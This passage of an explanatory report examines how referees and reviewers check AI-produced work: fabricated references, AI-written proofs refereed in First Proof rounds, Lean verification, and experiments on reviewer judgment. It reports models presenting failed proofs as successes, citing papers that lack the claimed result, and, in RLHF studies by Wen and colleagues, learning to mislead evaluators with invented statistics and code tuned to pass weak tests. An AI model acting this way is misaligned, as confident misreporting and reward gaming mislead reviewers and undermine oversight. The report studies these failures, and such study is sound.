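In practice, the share of correct flags would be far lower than in this test, because problematic references are much rarer than in the test set, where they made up nearly a third. At the arXiv rate for August 2025, 39 of 10,000 references would be fabricated. At the error rates in the table, Hallucinator would catch about 34 of them and wrongly flag about 3,900 sound references, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

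Three documents are a small test, and some of the errors came from how the tools read particular PDFs. The carefully built system that Xu and colleagues used did much better, wrongly flagging fewer than one reference in 1,000 after they filtered out extraction errors. But only 29% of its flags were invalid references, because invalid references are so rare. Another 51% were real works that people found only after a long search, and the rest were non-academic sources such as websites.

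Russinovich and colleagues used RefChecker, so false alarms may also have inflated their estimate that one in twenty papers has two fabrications. They used a stricter definition than the test did and searched the web again for unresolved references, so their error rate was presumably much lower. But even if the tool wrongly flagged only one sound reference in 200, about 2.6% of papers with 50 references would get two or more false flags by chance.

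Asking language models to judge whether references were valid worked worse. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and the models were right only 38% of the time on average. The most accurate, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. Most of the models were from 2025, and the researchers warn that the models may not have had full use of their search tools, so current models with working search could do much better.

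The databases that reviewers search are becoming less reliable. Sakai and colleagues found a paper listed in Google Scholar that does not exist, apparently because another paper had cited it. A reviewer who finds the title there may conclude that the paper exists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which make their own estimate too low because they counted a reference as real if several papers had cited the same title. It is safer to open the work itself, or the contents page of the journal or proceedings, and compare the details.

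### What conferences and journals now require

In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag hallucinations, but the 53 papers still passed review. Other organizers have since relied more on penalties and software. ICLR treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects the papers without further review. arXiv may ban authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, according to Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue has to accept their work before they can post it on arXiv.

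ACL 2026 rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted after confirming that they contained fabricated references. Their authors have to go through the normal resubmission process. Sakai and colleagues had argued against automatic penalties because authors may have copied a bad database entry in good faith. The researchers preferred to give authors a tool to run before submitting.

Xu and colleagues note that *Nature*, *Science* and IEEE require authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure does not show that a reference exists. Of the 94 researchers they surveyed, 66 firmly supported automatic checks at submission and 3 opposed them.

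EMNLP 2026 has the strictest policy. GPTZero announced that its software would check every reference in every submission, and that senior members of the program committee would examine the flagged ones. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and bar all the authors from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. Because the penalty is so severe, and more than half of the references flagged in the audit by Xu and colleagues turned out to be real, the committee has to search thoroughly before it calls a reference unverifiable.

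## What expert referees find in AI-written proofs

Anyone can expose an invented reference by looking it up, but to expose a wrong proof, somebody has to follow the argument and find the step that fails. Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2006, thinks language models are much better at sounding right than at being right. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, he says that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible writer too and would "emphasize the wrong things", but that "AI has broken that signal".

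Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University helps run First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems with unpublished solutions. After its first round, in February 2026, he said in the Scientific American article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the results were difficult to check. He said you would almost say of some mistakes that "No human who would know what all these words mean" would make them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says in the same article that models cite a published result as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation.

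This expert testimony deserves some weight, but none of the three gives a count. People also remember a convincing proof that turned out to be absurd better than a dull one that was correct. Tests in which referees grade every solution are better evidence.

### Confident failure in 2025

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a school contest in which every answer is a full proof. Each model tried each problem four times, and two expert judges marked every attempt out of seven. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven averaged 2 or less. Yet the models presented almost every attempt as a success, and Petrov and colleagues name only two exceptions among the 264 attempts, both by OpenAI's o3 on the same problem. They write that human contestants typically know whether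 they have solved a problem, but they did not measure this.

The judges also found that o3-mini and o1-pro presented their proofs clearly and logically, but these models averaged only 0.9 and 1.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, though it sometimes included rough working in the proof or put an entire proof inside the box meant for a final answer. Petrov and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained its models specifically to write coherently. If so, their clarity was a result of that training and not evidence that the mathematics was sound.

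All these models are now obsolete, and First Proof has since tested AI on research problems instead of school contest problems. In its first round the organizers published ten problems from their own work and let anyone try them for a week. Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google DeepMind's appeared to be correct, according to Scientific American, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. OpenAI's *first proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems people had picked the best of a few attempts. Harvard FAS reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, so for the next round they ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

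### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results of First Proof's second round. According to Nature, the round was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

Mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had already solved, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. The organizers tested four systems on the problems. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were "harnesses", programs that call one or more models many times and check or combine the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. One harness, ProofCouncil, returned nothing on one problem because of server errors, which left 39 solutions. Tao was on the team behind the UCLA harness.

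Thirty specialists refereed the solutions, with two or three assigned to each, and random animal names replaced the systems' names. "Minor revisions" meant that any errors were easy to correct, and "major revisions" meant that a flaw would take significant work to repair. The organizers told the referees not to grade a comprehensible, correct solution below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. This rule makes the grades much more useful than the publication decisions in the study of preprints, because referees could not fail a correct proof for its prose.

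| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution.

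The referees seldom disagreed about grades, and the editors' summaries describe only two splits, both over solutions by ProofCouncil. On Problem 1, one referee chose "flawless" and the other "minor revisions". On Problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions. Neither disagreement was about whether the solution should pass. The summaries don't list every referee's grade, so there may have been other splits. The referees also worked in the same place for two days and could ask each other mathematical questions. Still, specialists with enough time could evidently agree on which proofs were sound.

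The referees also knew that a machine had written every proof. The organizers included no human proofs, so we can't tell from the test whether the same referees would have been as suspicious of an ordinary submission, or whether people fail differently on these problems. Nobody planted known errors either, so we don't know how many mistakes the referees missed in the 17 passing solutions.

### The October test

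First Proof repeated the exercise in October 2026 with ten new problems and stronger models. *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems, and about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This time a wrong solution lost points. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, an unsubmitted problem scored 0, and 0.5 or better counted as correct.

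Because of the penalty, a system can score better by not submitting an answer. If a right answer always earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, a system with probability p of being right would average p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points per submission, which is positive only if p is above one half.

ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, a harness called MerLean solved four, and Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, solved three and declined to submit solutions to five. That is a clear change from 2025, when models presented nearly every failure as a success, but two of Siege's five submissions were still incorrect.

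The mathematics had improved much more than the writing. First Proof (2026) reports that about a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had negative average scores for exposition. At most one of the ten was wrong, so at least two of the badly written solutions were correct. A referee who rejected solutions for poor writing would therefore have rejected mostly good proofs. Approving all ten unread would have been right at least nine times in ten, because a high base rate makes even a useless check look reliable, as it did for the improved machine in the earlier invented example.

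### Clear writing and correct mathematics

The June summaries discuss each solution separately, which allows a closer look at Tao's claim. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 was "generally lucid and readable", but its most crucial step was missing and all the referees rejected it. The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 7 was correct, although it was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Two solutions to Problem 6 earned the top grade although the referees disliked the writing of both. One referee called the UCLA version "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

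The organizers required every solution to be a TeX document that compiled properly, so the first of Aaronson's ten signs would have caught none of the 22 failures.

Nonsense on the page is still a good reason to suspect a proof, even though readable prose has become a poor reason to trust one. Nine of Momus's ten solutions failed, and several also had obvious faults. The referees found sentences they could not parse, and one passage about evaluating a "ring at a vector space". Another solution stated two false inequalities on its first page. If all the lengths in the problem double, the left side of each inequality grows 16-fold and the right side 32-fold, so neither can hold at every scale. This is the sort of error Abouzaid had in mind. The Momus team reports that a timeout or similar fault corrupted at least four calls, which may explain some of these faults.

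Admissions of failure were also more common than in 2025. In five of the 19 rejected solutions, the AI system acknowledged that its proof was incomplete, although in one of the five it then carried on as if it had a full proof. None of the five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own, but two came from harnesses built mainly on that model. OpenAI's prompt may be the reason, since it included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". A referee of ordinary submissions doesn't know what prompt the author used, so can't tell how far to trust a confident tone.

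### Detail in the wrong place

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a recurring theme in the reports was that the AI systems tended to work through the routine parts of an argument meticulously and pass quickly over the most difficult step. The justification given for that step was sometimes "standard arguments" and sometimes a citation to a paper that did not contain the result.

This is awkward for Tao's version of the claim, because by this account the models emphasize the wrong things, just as his terrible mathematician does. The models, however, do so in competent prose, with numbered lemmas and a bibliography.

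Missing steps can also mislead referees who learned on human work. Mathematicians omit routine steps, so a missing step in an expert's paper suggests that the author found it easy. In these AI-written solutions, the missing step often contained the whole difficulty of the problem. According to the editors' summaries, the decisive step in eight of the 22 failed solutions rested on a citation that did not support it or on an appeal to standard arguments.

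ChatGPT's attempt at Problem 4 is the clearest example. The problem, set by Larry Guth of MIT, asks for a proof of an inequality about maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT's solution included a "Quoted Theorem" practically equivalent to that inequality and credited it to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth, but the paper contains no such statement. One referee wrote that the solution "trivially deduces the desired theorem from the one it hallucinated". All three referees noticed the false citation, and a non-specialist could have found it by checking Proposition 9.1.

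### One rejected proof

ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 shows how much harder the check can be. The problem was to determine whether a certain equation has at most one invariant measure, which is a probability distribution over the possible states that stays the same as time passes. The equation describes a quantity that spreads out like heat and fluctuates randomly, with an extra push wherever its value is zero.

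The solution claimed a complete proof that it does. It first showed correctly that an invariant measure exists, which is fairly easy. It then turned to uniqueness and named the right fact as the "key point".

A standard argument for uniqueness shows why that fact matters. Suppose μ is an invariant measure that does not split into smaller invariant pieces, and that a second invariant measure exists. Then some invariant measure ν gives probability one to a set of states to which μ gives probability zero. Suppose also that, from every starting state, the system's time-averaged probability of being in a set is zero whenever μ gives that set probability zero. If the system starts from ν, its time-averaged distribution is still ν, because ν is invariant. So ν must also give its own probability-one set probability zero, which is impossible. Therefore ν does not exist, and μ is the only invariant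 measure.

The solution's key fact came from a published result that holds only for almost every starting state, meaning all states except a set to which μ gives probability zero. The second measure ν could be concentrated entirely on that exceptional set, in which case the argument would not apply to it. All three referees recommended rejection, and one described the error as claiming the property "everywhere rather than almost everywhere".

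A reader would have seen a correct first half, an honest label on the hard step and a reference in the right place. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate the error. The error doesn't fit Abouzaid's remark very well, since a person who knew all the words could easily confuse "every" with "almost every". A referee could catch the error only by comparing the cited theorem with the sentence that used it.

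The missing step also required substantial work. In ProofCouncil's solution to the same problem, the main lemma controls the push at zero, and the proof then uses it to establish a property of this kind for the equation. Its referees judged the proof correct and novel, and rated it essentially flawless.

### Whether the pattern can serve as a cue

Excessive detail about easy steps would help referees sort proofs only if it were more common in wrong proofs than in correct ones, and it doesn't seem to be. All four solutions to Problem 7 passed, though they all explained standard facts at greater length than a mathematician would. A correct solution to Problem 9 even justified (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

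Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, found a similar habit in correct proofs of much easier results. They had three models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, using only what Euclid had established up to that point, and compared the citations with those in the standard English edition. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions, postulates and other basic principles, compared with 13% of the human ones. Claude Opus 4.6 made only 26 errors in three runs through the book, and an automatic check found none in single runs by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. These models evidently start from the basics even when their proofs are correct, so a referee who treats this as a warning sign will raise many false alarms.

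In that study, the propositions that Opus got wrong had longer human proofs, averaging 755 words, compared with 153 for those where its citations matched the human ones exactly. This and the June reports favour starting with the hardest part of a proof, as one of Greiffenhagen's referees did, although Ord's analysis of long tasks had suggested that a machine's error could be at any step. Litt's remark about mistakes in tedious calculations is a reason not to skip the easy pages altogether.

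Phrases such as "standard argument" and "well known" are easier to spot. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, tested whether such phrases help find gaps in eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and weaker model, of three problems from First Proof's first round. A program picked out sentences containing the phrases, and another model judged whether each sentence asserted something important without support. In one proof, the false claim that decided the answer appeared as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The method confirmed five sentences as unsupported, and all five were real gaps. It missed the errors in four of the eight proofs, where Gemini had applied a real theorem or formula where it did not hold and had used no telltale phrase.

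All eight proofs were wrong, so the five-out-of-five result does not show how often the method would flag a correct one. These phrases also appear in correct solutions. In its passing solution to Problem 9, ProofCouncil called some results "standard" that came from recent papers.

Bad citations look more promising as a warning sign. In the June test, the editors noted a wrong, misleading or unsupportive citation in at least 10 of the 22 solutions that failed and in 4 of the 17 that passed. By that count, bad citations were about twice as common in failed solutions. But 12 of the 25 solutions with no bad citation noted also failed. These numbers are small, and a referee who has already judged a proof inadequate may check its references more strictly.

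Missing citations were not a sign of mathematical errors. At least 10 of the 17 passing solutions lacked a reference they should have had. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 2 followed a recent paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, down to the labels on the points, without citing it. A journal would probably have rejected it immediately, but the mathematics was sound, partly because it drew on Schwartz's sound work.

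So the pattern is more useful for deciding where to read than for sorting proofs. A referee can find the step on which the whole proof depends, open the source it cites and compare the two statements word for word, which takes far less time than checking everything. But the referee has to know which step is the hard one. The June referees had an advantage because they were specialists and the problems already had human solutions to compare.

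### Whether a machine's proof is harder to check

In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, the philosophers Tanswell and Berg argue that a model's proof is harder to check than a person's. They call this the "reverse centaur" argument, because a centaur is a person helped by a machine, and here the person is left to tidy up after the machine. They point out that models produce likely text, which sounds plausible whether or not it is true. They conclude that human checking cannot give a model's proof the mathematical justification it lacked to begin with, however reliable the models become.

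The referees' comments lend some support to the part about difficulty. One solution to Problem 7 was hard to verify because it did not specify which method was used to compute a key quantity. On Problem 8, the referees spent a long time on a claim that ProofCouncil had wrongly presented as known. They eventually agreed that it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. One referee of Problem 10 estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair a solution whose approach was correct.

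But none of this evidence compares machine proofs with human ones. Human papers also leave out methods and leave gaps for referees to fill. The June referees wrote at least 78 reports during a two-day meeting, or less than a working day for a solution of up to 12 pages. Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated that refereeing an average journal paper takes eight to ten hours. To show that machine proofs are harder to referee, someone would have to time the same referees on human and machine proofs of the same theorems and count the errors they missed.

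The conclusion about justification is harder to accept. Tanswell and Berg discuss the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's proposal that a proof must be able to convince a relevant expert just through consideration of each of its steps. That test doesn't depend on who wrote the steps. If three specialists read ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 and each step convinces them, they seem to have the same reason to believe the theorem as they would if a colleague had written the solution, even though the reading took longer.

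The argument is much stronger against refereeing as people actually practise it. A referee who believes the second half of a paper because the first half was excellent is relying on the author's competence, and so are editors when they hold the author responsible for errors. This is often reasonable with a human author, but when the author is a model, an excellent first half is weak evidence about the second, as ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 shows. So referees would have to check everything themselves, and few have the time.

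### What a proof checker settles

Tao proposes making the models write their proofs in a formal language, which he told Live Science would in principle solve most of the problem. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the declared axioms and results it has already checked, so a proof cannot appeal to "standard arguments" in place of a step. A citation in Lean has to name an existing theorem and satisfy its exact conditions, so Lean would have rejected the proof that confused "every" with "almost every".

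The most striking case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed both that proof and a 76,000-line version that followed on November 25.

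With a formal proof, a referee no longer has to judge the writing or follow every case. But people still have to read the statement of the theorem. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Tao among its authors, stress that the kernel establishes only that a particular formal statement follows from the declared axioms. A translation into Lean can compile, and have a valid proof, and still mean something other than the original. For example, someone might try to state that there is always a prime larger than n:

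```lean
theorem looks_like_euclid (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, Nat.Prime p → p > n :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

Lean accepts this one-line proof. But the arrow means "if … then", so the theorem is only that there is some number p that is larger than n if p is prime. Zero is such a number because it is not prime. The correct statement uses "and" (`∧`) instead of the arrow and needs a real proof. The kernel cannot detect the mistake because it has no access to what the author meant.

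People must also check the axioms. Lean lets a user declare any statement an axiom, including the theorem itself, and then "prove" the theorem from it in one step. It also has a placeholder, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. Both are easy to find, because the command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, and a reviewer should ask for an explanation of any others.

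These checks are manageable for the four-colour theorem because it is easy to state and mathematicians have had decades to examine it. Few results get that much attention. In early October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of them, while the other 58% still depended on human readers. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

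A mathematician also has to judge whether a result is new and whether it matters. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, when it had found existing solutions in the literature. Lean would have accepted a formal proof of each, since it does not check whether a result is new.

Tanswell and Berg argue that computer verification cannot close the gap in justification either, but they quote a good reply from Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of formal proof: "you can choose your level of paranoia". Anyone who doubts the checker can run the proof on another machine or with another checker. The remaining risk is mostly in the statement, which a person can read and which is usually far shorter than the proof.

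Some questions don't have a statement to formalize in advance. Problem 9 in the June test asked for a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a description of a natural collection of objects that the numbers count. Three systems found correct answers, all different from each other and from the human one. Lean could have confirmed that each formula gives the right numbers, but no proof checker tests whether a description is natural, and the referees' main reservation was that all three seemed a little unnatural.

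## Experiments on how reviewers judge machine-made work

The First Proof referees knew that a machine had written every solution, and nobody could say how many errors they missed. An experiment can avoid both problems if researchers take work they already know to be right or wrong, change one thing about it, such as the author's name or the tone, and count how often people accept the wrong work. Very few experiments do all of this with experienced reviewers. Researchers have mostly either given real machine errors to students and freelancers or studied professionals without counting the errors they caught.

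### Training a model to win approval

When developers train a chatbot on human feedback, they train a separate reward model to predict how people will rate the chatbot's answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. This makes the answers more accurate only to the extent that the raters can tell right from wrong.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers harder to catch. They showed people output from small, now obsolete models before and after this training, without telling them which was which.

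In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right, though reading the whole passage would take about 15. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle, and ten computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write their own tests and run the program. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the puzzle's official tests, which averaged 34 per puzzle.

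The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, using a reward model built on either ratings of similar arguments or general chatbot ratings. They counted false acceptances only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | False acceptance, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
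| Passages, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained models gave hardly any more correct answers than the untrained ones. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Laziness doesn't explain the result for programs, since the students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds, against 540 for the untrained one).

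The evaluators' comments show which cues had failed. Before training, the passage model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which people noticed easily. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent, and it supported some of them with invented statistics. The students judging programs often looked first for common slips, such as reading past the end of a list, and the trained model made fewer of these. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed a student's first test, but some from the trained model passed all of the three to five tests a student wrote.

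The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet students accepted more of them, probably because of how the model was rewarded. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing each puzzle's two easiest tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. The training therefore targeted the same check that the students later used. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model got more answers right, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

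### What was wrong with the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found serious faults in the passage task. The training software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text, and the reward model never received the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

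They then repeated one of the two passage setups with a stronger model, Llama 3.1, and gave the full text to both Llama 3.1 and the reward model. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but cut the text as before, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text accounted for most of the gain.

Wen and colleagues told their critics that they deliberately limited the reward model's information, since real raters don't have time to read everything either. That is a fair point about raters. But a developer would not normally train a model on questions it cannot answer, so the passage results are poor evidence about what ordinary training does.

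The findings about people are more reliable. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and the evaluators did accept more wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The software cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Nobody has retrained that model without the limits, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the rise from 31.3% to 45.7%.

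Two later studies fit the worry that reviewers' usual cues fail on machine-made work. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which used language models as the checkers, found that answers from stronger models had fewer surface errors. When those answers were wrong, they were harder to catch, because an early mistake carried through the rest of a well-structured solution. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback increased the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, while empty rhetoric and unverified claims also became more common. Neither study measured how often people accept wrong work, so neither can replace repeating the human experiment with a current model.

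### Putting an AI label on human code

A reviewer may also treat a code change differently just because it is labeled as machine-written. To measure this, researchers show reviewers the same code and vary only the label.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) recruited 32 software practitioners from 20 organizations. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, which came from pre-October 2021 versions of two open-source projects. But some segments had a header that credited a fictional AI tool, CodeForgeAI, and gave the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Half the participants saw a given segment with the header, and half saw it without.

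Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for short, simple segments, about 5 seconds (33%) for six lines of nested conditions, and about 15 seconds (60%) for a more complex segment of 25 lines. The label did not change how far their eyes moved between resting points. Short movements suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took more time over labelled code but were no more thorough. Many participants believed they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly.

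The files also contained seeded errors, which are known mistakes that researchers place in the material. Khojah and colleagues did not score whether participants found these errors, and told participants that the study would not assess their performance. The study therefore isolates the effect of the label. It can't show whether the extra time helped anyone find errors, and it provides no evidence about machine errors, because the code contained none.

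Reviewers may have spent the extra time because of how the labelled code was presented, rather than because they were suspicious of it. The header and its code were highlighted, and the prompt gave reviewers something to compare the code with. Fourteen of the 32 said they had used the prompt, and some looked back and forth between it and the code. Unlabelled segments had neither the highlighting nor the prompt. A fairer comparison would have highlighted those segments too, and given them a human author's name and a description of the task.

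The interviews are more revealing because they show that the label changed how participants interpreted other cues. A game developer said that when a person writes oddly complex code, "they went through the effort of writing this, so there's probably a reason", but that the same complexity in AI code looks strange. Twelve participants changed what they looked for in labelled code. Those who trusted AI expected sound logic and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted it concentrated on the logic, so at least one group had the wrong priorities for the same code.

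Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, ran a similar experiment before language models wrote much code. Ten students reviewed six bug fixes to a Java charting program, each labelled as the work of either a person or an automatic repair tool. The students spent more time looking at the tests when a fix was labelled as machine-made, and more time on the code when it was labelled as human-made. The label made no significant difference to how often they accepted a fix, how accurate they were or how long they took, but an experiment with ten people could only have detected a very large difference.

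Looking at the tests can be a good or a bad habit. Repair tools of that period often produced fixes that passed the available tests without correcting the underlying fault, so a careful reviewer would want to know what the tests left out. Eye tracking can't show whether a reviewer is looking for those gaps or is simply reassured by the tests.

In by far the largest of these experiments, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed the same four pieces of code. A note with each piece said whether the author had used AI and whether the author was junior ("Level 1") or very senior ("Principal"). The AI label made no detectable difference to how the engineers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they left. But the same code scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher when the note said a senior engineer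 had written it, and the engineers considered it more readable and more secure.

Familiarity probably explains the missing AI effect, since 97.8% of the engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite earlier work by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The difference came entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the label, which was part of an ordinary commit message. The researchers did not ask each participant whether they had noticed it.

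Reviewers may rely more on a developer's rank as they gain experience. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) showed 37 students fixes labelled as the work of senior or junior developers. The label changed which parts of the code the students looked at but did not significantly affect their decisions. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that professionals, unlike students, have learned to use rank as a sign of expertise.

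An unbiased reviewer can still be inaccurate. Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft experiment contained seeded bugs, but the listed outcomes do not include whether the engineers found them. If the usual cues are less valid for AI-written code, a reviewer who treats it exactly like human-written code will make more mistakes on it.

### Guessing without a label

Many authors don't disclose their use of AI, so a reviewer who wants to read machine-made work differently has to recognize it first. In the best-known test of this skill, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, 2022) showed 4,600 people personal profiles for job, dating and home-rental sites, some written by people and some by GPT-3-era language models. Participants identified the source correctly 50–52% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Neither a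 bonus for accuracy nor immediate feedback raised the rate above 52%.

Participants tended to make the same mistakes, so their guesses were not random. They were 5% more likely to attribute a profile to a machine if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be machine-written. They also wrongly took long words and unusual phrases as signs of a machine, and mentions of family as a sign of a person. They were right to suspect nonsensical profiles, which were 23% more likely to be machine-written, and repetitive ones, which were 47% more likely. Someone who used only these two cues would have been right 58.8% of the time.

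Jakesch and colleagues then selected machine-written profiles that had the features people associate with human writing. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. So a cue for spotting machine text, like a cue for quality, can fail once someone selects for it.

Newer models write differently, and a specialist reading in their own field may do better than a member of the public reading dating profiles. The mistake about grammar still matters, because a reviewer who takes clumsy English as a sign of AI will suspect mostly human authors, especially those writing in a second language. The experiment also tested only whether people could identify the author, not whether they could judge if a text was true.

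### Length, confidence and explanations

In other experiments, participants know that a machine wrote the answers, and the researchers vary how it presents them. These experiments mostly use members of the public and general questions, so their results apply better to reviewers working outside their specialty than to experts who check the argument.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right, based on its explanation. Most had no expertise in the subject. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the uncertainty in the model's internal probabilities, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.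 Similarly, the evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from a fictional model. The answer was right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the model, which is a direct measure of acceptance.

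| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the first row, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time and 189 of the 308 never opened one. All the sources were real and relevant, but some participants said that having sources at all made an answer more credible, so fabricated sources could easily have had the opposite effect.

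Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One began with the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People still accepted these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier. Contradictions were among the signs of error that disappeared from the passage model's arguments after Wen and colleagues trained it.

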